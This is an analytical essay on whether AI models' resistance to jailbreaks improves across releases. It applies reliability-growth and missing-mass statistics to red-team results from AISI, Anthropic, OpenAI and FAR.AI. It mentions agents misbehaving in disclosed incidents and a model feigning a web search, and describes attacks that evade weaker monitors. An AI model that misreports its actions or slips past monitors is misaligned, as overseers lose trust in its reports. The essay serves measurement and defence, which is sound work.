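A developer's past releases could supply the confidence figure. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, ten consecutive releases, each no worse than the last, would justify about 92% confidence that the next will be no worse either. Even that record leaves 8% doubt, close to the 10% that dominated the first calculation. The red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found that not all real records are free of regressions.

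AISI found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). This suggests that a higher capability score is a poor reason to expect a new release to have better safeguards than the last. However, AISI compared different models, not each model with its predecessor, so the result does not measure what a release inherits from the one before it.

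AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defenses. Finding a jailbreak took much longer for the later of two leading systems, which AISI attributes to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair. If this is right, evidence that a developer worked as hard on the new release's safeguards as on the old one's should count for more than any benchmark score. AISI also explains that greater capability can make a system easier to attack, because an attacker may talk to the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret. A new release that can interpret more codes could therefore fail more often even if it keeps every old patch.

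Replaying old jailbreaks on a new release tests more directly whether the old fixes carried over. OpenAI included jailbreaks from earlier periods in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a developer has 50 patched jailbreaks that all work on an unpatched system, and none works on the new release. If the 50 are a fair sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the new release has lost no more than about 6% of the old fixes.

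This makes it very unlikely that the new release has gone back to the unpatched state, but it could still fail 0.5 times an hour because of new faults, which the old jailbreaks may not trigger. A clean replay is also weaker evidence if the developer trained the new model on the same 50 prompts, since Peng and colleagues found that a patch can work less well on unseen variants. A better replay would include new variants of each jailbreak, written by people outside the training team. A bad result is easier to interpret. If 20 of the 50 jailbreaks work again, the developer should not count the old release's quiet hours as evidence for the new one.

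### Miles driven through software updates

Self-driving cars offer a better record of AI failures over time. California let companies test them on public roads with a driver ready to take over, and required each company to report its disengagements. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyzes four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019.

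Their model multiplies the miles that a car drove each day by a disengagement rate per 1,000 miles, which can change over time:

λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × *x*(*t*).

Here *x*(*t*) is the daily distance in thousands of miles and λ₀(*t*) is the rate that should fall if the technology improves. Hong and colleagues tried three standard curves for λ₀, including the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto, as well as a flexible curve that can follow irregular changes. The curves are functions of calendar time and have no breaks for new software, so the model treats each company's technology as one continuing system.

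*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* later used the same data to estimate a steady monthly change for each company.

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end | Monthly change in the later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% |
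| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | constant at 0.6 | +0.8% |

Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. The evidence is good for Cruise but weaker for the others. Pony AI's hundredfold improvement depends on a very high starting rate, and all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars driving only about ten miles a day. For Waymo, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that the monthly counts varied about twice as much as random independent events would. After allowing for this, the data are consistent with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. Two years of data were therefore not enough to establish that Waymo was improving, even though it had the most miles and the most disengagements of the four.

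The flexible curve fitted better than any standard curve for every company except Zoox, and much better for Waymo and Pony AI. Progress was apparently less smooth than growth models assume. Software updates or route changes might explain some of the irregularity, but the data lack the information needed to check, including even the type of road where each disengagement happened.

Exposure is still much better recorded for self-driving cars than for chatbots. Companies had to report how far each car drove in autonomous mode each month and, from December 2017, the date of each disengagement. Every test car had a driver watching for trouble, so miles without an incident were recorded too. A chatbot company can count conversations but not the hours outsiders spend planning attacks, and people who try for a week and fail have little reason to report it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*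 notes that exposure is rarely recorded for AI systems, and that no public database yet links AI agents' failures in the field to their exposure and software versions.

Growth models can be useful for road-test data even when the software changes during testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fits several to 51 months of Waymo disengagements and finds that they could extrapolate the trend well, especially after recalibration, which corrects a model using its own past errors. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recommends using these forecasts only to plan further road tests, not to decide whether a car is safe.

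Disengagements of a self-driving car depend on the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers take over when they don't need to, and inattentive ones miss real dangers. As the car improves, its driver may trust it more and watch less carefully, so the number of disengagements can fall faster than the danger does.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends some road testing for every software version, partly because a downward trend in failures can hide a bad update, and the decision to release concerns only the latest update. This reason applies equally to AI models.

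Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version might need. In their example, an assessor wants 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. An assessor with no prior knowledge needs 275 million miles without a fatality. One who is already 90% confident that the car, Version A, is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million.

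The company then replaces Version A with Version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, B needs about 19 million miles without a fatality, and at 80% confidence about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. In the worst case, the 20% doubt is the chance that B is just bad enough to miss the requirement, and miles driven by A do little to rule that out. Under the formula, even unlimited fatality-free miles by A would not reduce the 170 million much below 160 million. If the company could instead show directly that B had a 90% chance of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough without any evidence from A.

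## What the public record of jailbreaks can and cannot support

The public record of jailbreaks contains only what testers and companies choose to publish, whereas California collects the mileage of every self-driving test car. Most of the record comes from AISI, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own products, and from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against models from four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The main published tests are as follows.

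| Date | System and tester | Topic | Search effort | Universal jailbreaks found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Unnamed leading system, AISI | Biology | 10 minutes by an expert | One, already public | No patch reported |
| Six months later | Another leading system, AISI | Biology | Over 7 hours by an expert | One, new | No patch reported |
| 2024 | Prototype classifiers, Anthropic bounty | Weapons | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None | Anthropic built a new version |
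| February 2025 | New classifiers, Anthropic public demo | Chemical weapons | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One, plus a borderline case | Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, AISI | Cyberattacks | 6 hours by experts | One | Several updates, but AISI could not verify the final version |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic bounty | High-risk topics | Over 1,000 hours | None | An outsider's later claim, which Anthropic disputes |
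| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, AISI | Cyberattacks | Several rounds, often hours per find | Some in every round | OpenAI mitigated those reported, but AISI expects more |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, FAR.AI | Five topics | 1,500 fixed attacks on each | None | – |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI | Five topics | 1,500 fixed attacks | 249 | FAR.AI told the company |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5, FAR.AI | Five topics | 1,500 fixed attacks | 448 | FAR.AI told the company |

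AISI also reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by late 2025. This is strong evidence that all of those systems had faults, but it does not show how long each search took. Only three rows give the time a particular expert search took to succeed, and those rows most resemble the data for a growth model.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

Suppose an expert finds universal jailbreaks in a system at a constant rate, so that the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. A wait is longer than 3.69 times the mean 2.5% of the time, and shorter than 0.0253 times the mean another 2.5% of the time. Dividing an observed wait by these two numbers therefore gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean. For a single wait of seven hours, the interval runs from 1.9 to 276 hours, and for a single wait of ten minutes, it runs from 2.7 minutes to 6.6 hours.

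Although the two intervals overlap, chance is an unlikely explanation for such different waits when this pair is considered on its own. If both waits had the same mean, the earlier one's share of their combined length would be equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The later wait would be at least 42 times as long only if that share were 1/43 or less, which has a probability of 1/43. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two means runs from 1.1 to about 1,600.

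But AISI picked this pair to illustrate a trend. It had evaluated more than 30 systems and does not say how many it had timed in this way. If it had timed ten equally robust systems once each, the longest time would have been more than 42 times the shortest in nearly half of such experiments, so choosing the most striking pair could easily have produced a gap this large by chance.

The exponential assumption may also understate the evidence for improvement. An expert may have to get past a model's training and then past a classifier, and waits made up of several steps vary less than exponential ones. If each find takes two steps of equal average length, a 42-fold ratio between equally robust systems would arise only about once in 630 tries. So the statistical case for some improvement could be much stronger or weaker than the one-in-43 figure suggests, depending on details that AISI has not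 published.

I would be more worried about what the clock measured, if the times were to be used as data.

The ten minutes covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, but not the hours other people had spent inventing it. The seven hours covered developing a new attack. Because the two times measure partly different work, 42 is not a ratio of two discovery rates. The comparison does suggest that public attacks no longer worked well enough on the later system, which is progress against anyone who relies on them.

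Davies, who presented the same two attack times in a talk in December 2025, described time to attack as "a pretty rough metric". In his other examples, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, while recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The 30-fold difference between topics within one model is nearly as large as the 42-fold difference between the two releases, so a record that mixes topics could show a steep improvement or decline without any change in the safeguards. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* accordingly limits the trend to certain models and categories of request.

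### Three finds on a growth curve

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a third figure for the time needed to develop a jailbreak. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check the final configuration because of a problem with the version it received, so the record contains no independent retest of the attempted fix.

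If an analyst ignores every difference between the three systems and treats the times as successive gaps in the testing of one program, the gaps are 0.17, 7 and 6 hours, and ζ, the average number of faults already removed, is 1.44. This exceeds the threshold of 1, so the Jelinski–Moranda model gives a finite estimate of *N* = 3, which would mean that AISI had found the last universal jailbreak by April 2026.

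The same gaps are 63% as likely if the supply of jailbreaks is unlimited and experts find one every 4.4 hours on average. The Duane–Crow model, fitted to the same three finds, predicts the next one about seven hours away. The Laplace statistic is −1.1, well short of the −1.64 that would suggest a trend. Three finds are too few to tell whether experts will find another jailbreak within hours or never find one again.

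AISI then tested GPT-5.6 and, according to OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The estimate that no faults remained was wrong, as the same kind of estimate was at least thirteen times for Musa's System 3. The Duane–Crow forecast looks much better, but "often within hours" is too vague to score it, and a forecast of "some hours" would have fit equally well.

Even with exact times for every round, the analyst would be combining data from different kinds of search. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the policy's exact wording, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. Real attackers would have none of this information, so they would probably need longer. AISI's methods have also changed. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended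 systems. The titles of its red team's later posts, up to November 2026, mention sabotage, cheating and monitoring but not jailbreaks.

The time available for testing also varies. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. If the mean wait for a jailbreak is 20 hours, a team with 40 hours has an 86% chance of finding one, and a team with eight hours has a 33% chance. Companies that gave testers less time would therefore appear to release safer models.

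### Thousands of hours without a find

Unlike AISI's tests, Anthropic's early tests include a count of hours that produced nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. If the rate of discovery were constant, no finds in 3,000 hours would give 95% confidence that the mean time to find one is more than 1,000 hours.

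The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all the questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is compatible with a mean wait of anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

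These waits are far longer than AISI's seven hours, but they don't show that Anthropic's classifiers were hundreds of times stronger. The participants differed widely in ability, and adding up their hours treats a beginner's hour as equal to an expert's and many short attempts as equal to one long one. The 183 people averaged about 16 hours each. If a universal jailbreak took 40 hours of practice on the system, they could easily have spent 3,000 hours without finding one, while one persistent expert would have succeeded within a week.

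Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when a bounty program of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. Taken at face value, this puts the mean wait above about 330 hours. Soon after the launch, an outsider claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic did not consider it a real jailbreak. Such judgments matter. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber requests led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

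Anthropic has since restored access and published a draft framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. Until testers agree on something like it, the number of failures in Fable 5 will depend on how each tester defines a failure. A growth model can use a strict or a loose definition, as long as it is the same for every entry.

### The same attacks on every model

FAR.AI's comparison is the closest to a proper experiment because it used the same attacks on every model and counted the attacks that failed. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a stock of mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 from the same stock. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they tried each attack on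 eight requests first, then on 24 more, and ran the full set only for attacks that worked at least half the time.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

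The differences between models are too large to be due to chance. About 6% of the random attacks were universal against Grok. Finding none in 1,000 attacks gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3% for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower limit of $14,200 follows from the same calculation. It also applies to Grok 4.5 on biology, where FAR.AI found no universal attacks either, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any safeguard.

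The dollar figures depend heavily on how cost is defined. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports $24 per jailbreak, which is total spending divided by the number found. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who wants only one jailbreak would spend $206 if they screen candidates cheaply before confirming them, and $954 if they don't. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, a gap as wide as the one between AISI's two systems, but the order of the models stayed the same under every definition the team tried.

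The counts are probably too low, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in the 600 responses that people checked. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The grader's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown, because the 200 responses checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks.

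A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that in tests in June 2026, adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes and fixed disguises hardly worked. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5 in six hours and GPT-5.6 in every round. These results are compatible because AISI searched differently, had more access to GPT-5.6 and tested it before OpenAI had finished patching. The figure of "over $14,200" is therefore the price of one method of attack, and a better method may cost much less.

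FAR.AI's figures show how much the tester's skill matters. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, although both sets used the same techniques in the same month. If testers improved that much between two releases, a safeguard could become several times stronger and still appear weaker.

FAR.AI also ran both sets of attacks on some older models, a rare case of successive releases facing the same test. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none with the expert's attacks. In the other four areas it stayed about the same or rose, and the random attacks found more overall. A single growth curve for Grok would average an improvement and a deterioration. The comparison can't show improvement in the Claude and GPT models, because the attacks had already found none in Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

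### One model, two sets of figures

OpenAI's system cards look like a more regular source of data because they report many of the same measurements for each release. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 in every 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A plot of these two estimates would show the failure rate falling by 85% in under three months.

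Most or all of that fall came from a change in the measurement. OpenAI had substantially changed its simulation, and it warns that the April estimates are not comparable with the later figures. When OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation, the predicted violation rates were about the same on average, with no significant change for harassment.

OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult prompts also cannot be reliably compared across cards. On requests about violent wrongdoing, the April card gives GPT-5.5 a failure rate of 2.1%, and the July card gives it 6.0%. OpenAI explains that its graders and test sets change over time and that the later card may use a newer version of GPT-5.5. It advises readers to compare scores only within one table. An analyst who follows this advice can compare neighboring releases but cannot join the tables into one long series.

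OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This ranks the two releases but does not give the time an attacker would need to jailbreak either one. OpenAI also says that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, so any two of its recent releases differ by more than the removal of one fault.

### From search times to failures in use

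The record supports a limited claim of reliability growth. Some companies' systems now resist low-effort, widely known attacks that still work on their competitors' models. Timm and colleagues attribute this resistance to more than a year of work on layered defenses, and AISI likewise found that robustness depends mainly on the company's effort. The evidence that experts now need longer to find jailbreaks is weaker, and AISI was still finding jailbreaks for cyber requests within hours in mid-2026.

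None of this measures the failure rate in use, which also depends on how many people are searching for jailbreaks. Suppose ordinary users need 700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a hundred times as long as AISI's expert. If a thousand of them each try for an hour a week, together they will still find one about every five days.

Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it without searching for their own. The number of harmful answers then depends on how widely it spreads and how soon the company patches it. If users find a new jailbreak every 30 days on average and each works for three days, at least one is working about 10% of the time. If each works for 15 days, the figure is about 40%. A company could therefore reduce misuse considerably by patching faster, even if its system were no harder to break.

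Counts of blocked requests don't measure how often safeguards fail. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Stricter rules, better detection or more attackers could each raise that number, and it excludes any harmful activity the safeguards missed.

### What testers and companies leave out

The most important omission from the public record is failed searches, since published times to find a jailbreak usually come from successful ones. Suppose a jailbreak takes an expert 50 hours to find on average, and ten experts each attack the system for up to ten hours. About two of them will succeed, after about five hours on average. A reader who sees only those two times will conclude that a jailbreak takes about five hours to find, a tenth of the true average.

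Published jailbreak results often omit the effort spent on testing. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and four outside companies also attacked the system for over a month. Calculating a failure rate from either figure would require the number of separate jailbreaks found, and there is no obvious way to convert GPU-hours into hours of expert work.

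OpenAI publishes one retest of a patched jailbreak. The best attack from its automated search let the model complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, despite the safeguards. After further mitigations, the model completed none. This is good evidence that the patch stopped that attack, but stopping variants of it would be a harder test. AISI expects more testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it reported.

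It would also be useful to know how often testers find the same jailbreaks. If independent testers keep reporting the same few, those probably make up much of what such testers can find, whereas a stream of new ones suggests that many remain. Companies may know which reports overlap, but outsiders generally do not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, although its newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 allows publication once the timing is agreed.

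Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A public count of accepted reports could therefore make Grok look safer than Claude or GPT, although FAR.AI found the opposite when it tested them.

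Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by a common standard and tell every affected company. It would publish how frequent and severe the jailbreaks were for each model and how long they took to fix. The fixing times would be a major improvement because they would show how long each known jailbreak remained usable. But the frequency would still be a count of reports, with no record of how much searching it took to find the jailbreaks. To estimate a failure rate, the clearing house would also need testers to log every search, including those that found nothing, with the model version, the topic and the access they had.

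OpenAI's list of incidents involving its own AI agents has the same weakness. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), from Fortune, reports that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The rate of misbehavior can't be calculated from the list alone, because 19 incidents would be one per thousand tasks if the agents had carried out 19,000 tasks, but one per million if they had carried out 19 million.

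The concentration of incidents in May and June also does not show that the agents have improved since. OpenAI may take months to investigate and publish an incident, so many from August and September may still have been missing in October. If ten incidents occurred every month, and the company published half of them within three months and the rest later, a list compiled in October would include fewer incidents from September than from May. A growth model fitted to that list would falsely indicate improvement.

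## Estimates that do not need a growth curve

A growth model needs the times of successive failures and a steady measure of search effort, and the public record of jailbreaks contains little of either. Other methods don't need a trend. They use how often the same failure recurs, how much two teams' findings overlap, how close a model comes to failing, or how many tests it passes. AI developers already have much of the data these methods need.

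### Kinds of failure seen only once

Suppose a developer sorts 200 failure reports into kinds, and 40 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next report is of a new kind at 40/200, or 20%. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass, because it is the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen.

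The estimate works because any of the 200 reports could equally well have arrived last. The last report would have been new if no other report matched it, which is true of 40 of the 200. This argument holds however many kinds there are and however much their frequencies differ, as long as the reports are independent draws from a fixed population.

The estimate is slightly too high on average. A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* reports with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). If *s* is the number of one-off kinds, the expected value of *s*/*n* is therefore Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), whereas the missing mass after *n* reports averages Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*.

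The 20% is a share of failure reports, so converting it to a failure rate requires the number of conversations. If the 200 failures came from a million conversations, failures of unseen kinds occur about 40 times per million conversations. If they came from 10,000 conversations, the rate is about 4,000 per million. If the developer patched every known kind perfectly, only failures of unseen kinds would remain, so the developer can estimate the residual failure rate from the number of one-off kinds and the number of conversations, without a growth curve. The number of unseen kinds remains unknown.

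The developer has to keep counting repeats. If it patches each kind of failure at the first report, no kind can appear twice, and the estimate is 100% no matter how few kinds are left. Logging the attempts that a patch blocks would let the developer count the repeats.

The estimate also depends on how the developer groups the reports. For the chatbot with twelve jailbreak reports in a day, the missing mass is 100% if each prompt counts as its own kind, 58% if each combination of strategy and topic does, and 8% if each strategy does. All three can be correct, because "new" means something different under each grouping. The most useful grouping puts together the reports that the same patch would stop, so a developer whose patches block only exact prompts should use the 100% estimate.

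### Fuzzers, users and attackers

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs and another checks whether any of them causes an error. It compares fuzzing to ecologists sampling insects in a rain forest, with each path through the tested program as a species. If a fuzzer has tried ten million inputs and 1,000 paths have come up only once, the next input has about one chance in 10,000 of taking a new path.

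When no input has exposed an error, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will expose one. The bound is loose, since ten million independent inputs without an error would already give 95% confidence that fewer than one in three million inputs exposes one. The count of one-off paths is more useful for checking whether the search is still finding new behavior.

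Böhme tested the estimate on six open-source programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that it became more accurate as the runs got longer. But the fuzzer did not draw its inputs independently, because it used earlier results to choose later inputs. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) explain that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during a run, and propose new estimators that account for this.

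People who attack chatbots adapt too. A tester who gets a partial answer will try variations on it, so the earlier reports come from a search that the tester has since abandoned. Copying causes a different problem. If 1,800 people repeat a jailbreak they saw online, the 200 reports become 2,000 and the missing mass drops from 20% to 2%. The 2% is correct for the next report, but people who search for themselves are as likely as before to find something new, so a developer interested in them should count only independent discoveries.

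Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to people using a program before its general release. They interpret *s*/*n* as an upper bound on the probability that a user encounters an undiscovered defect, and test the bound on a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs.

| Encounters with bugs | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples where the estimate was high enough |
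|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The bound holds on average, but in small samples it is too low almost half the time. With 100 encounters, the estimate was high enough in about 89% of samples, mainly because all 20 bugs had turned up in those samples and nothing was left to underestimate. In the others at least one bug was missing, and each bug accounts for 5% of encounters. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five bugs had appeared exactly once, but on average only 0.6 did, so it was too low in nearly every sample that had missed a bug. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention formulas that add a margin for sampling error, which are more suitable when a real upper limit is needed.

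Every simulated user encounters a bug, so these percentages are shares of encounters. To estimate the risk per user, a developer must also count the users who encountered no bug.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug archives, which usually list a defect once no matter how many users encountered it. They recommend automatically recording how many users each defect affects. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to grade a random sample of conversations and count every failure of each kind. The result applies only to the current version, because fixing a common bug can expose users to bugs it had hidden.

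### Two teams and their overlap

Capture–recapture estimates how many faults two teams both missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that software engineers have applied it to faults found by separate inspectors and later to users' reports.

Suppose Team A finds 30 jailbreaks, Team B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of Team A's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the jailbreaks, the total is 20/0.4 = 50. The teams have found 38 between them, so 12 would remain. The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With eight shared finds the total would be 75, and with none it would be infinite.

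Red teams often use the same public techniques, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 100 jailbreaks, and two teams each have a 60% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the other 60. Each team will find about 30, and they will share about 15, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is then 30 × 30/15 = 60. Together the teams have found 45, so they will think 15 are left when there are 55.

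The estimate is too low even if the teams never talk to each other, because both tend to find the same easy jailbreaks. It also leaves out jailbreaks that neither team's methods can find. Choosing teams with different methods would reduce the error, but dividing the topics between them would make the overlap small and the estimate too high.

To use the method, a developer would have to give both teams the same version, withhold patches until both had finished, and decide in advance when two jailbreaks count as one. OpenAI had four outside companies attack GPT-5.6, so it may already have lists to compare. Even an accurate estimate of the total number of jailbreaks would not show how often the remaining ones succeed.

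### Counting failures in a developer's own traffic

A developer can estimate the rate of common failures by counting them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's practice of having a new model write fresh replies to past conversations. The test used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, and the forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

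The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. It involved the model using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release, did about as well as the simulation overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight. For ordinary use, the previous release's rates are a reasonable guide to the next one's, but they are least useful when the rates have changed.

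Counting failures doesn't work when they are rare. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

### Extending the worst cases in a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast failures too rare to observe. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Even when no prompt in a test gets a harmful answer, some come closer than others.

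Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻². As prompts become ten times rarer, the exponent halves from −4 to −2. If it keeps halving, one prompt in 10,000 will be above 10⁻¹ and one in 100,000 above 10^(−0.5), or 32%. The developer should then expect a deployment with 100,000 such prompts to include one that elicits the failure about a third of the time.

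The general method converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, the score that one prompt in *n* will exceed.

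They tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large.

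Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key word, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The prompts in the sample and the simulated deployment always came from the same source, and nobody adapted them to the model's replies. The results therefore support extrapolating to more prompts of the same sort, but not to attackers who learn from each refusal.

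### Later tests of the extrapolation

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

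These figures come from samples of only 44 prompts, and an offensive first word is very different from a harmful answer. When Schwarzer and Niekum instead extrapolated from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores, which included the length and toxicity of replies. The method does not have a consistent bias that a developer could correct.

A forecast can be far too low when the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is of that kind, a sample of 44 will miss it 96% of the time, but a deployment of 10,000 prompts will contain about ten. Checking that the sample resembles real traffic may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart at a large enough scale.

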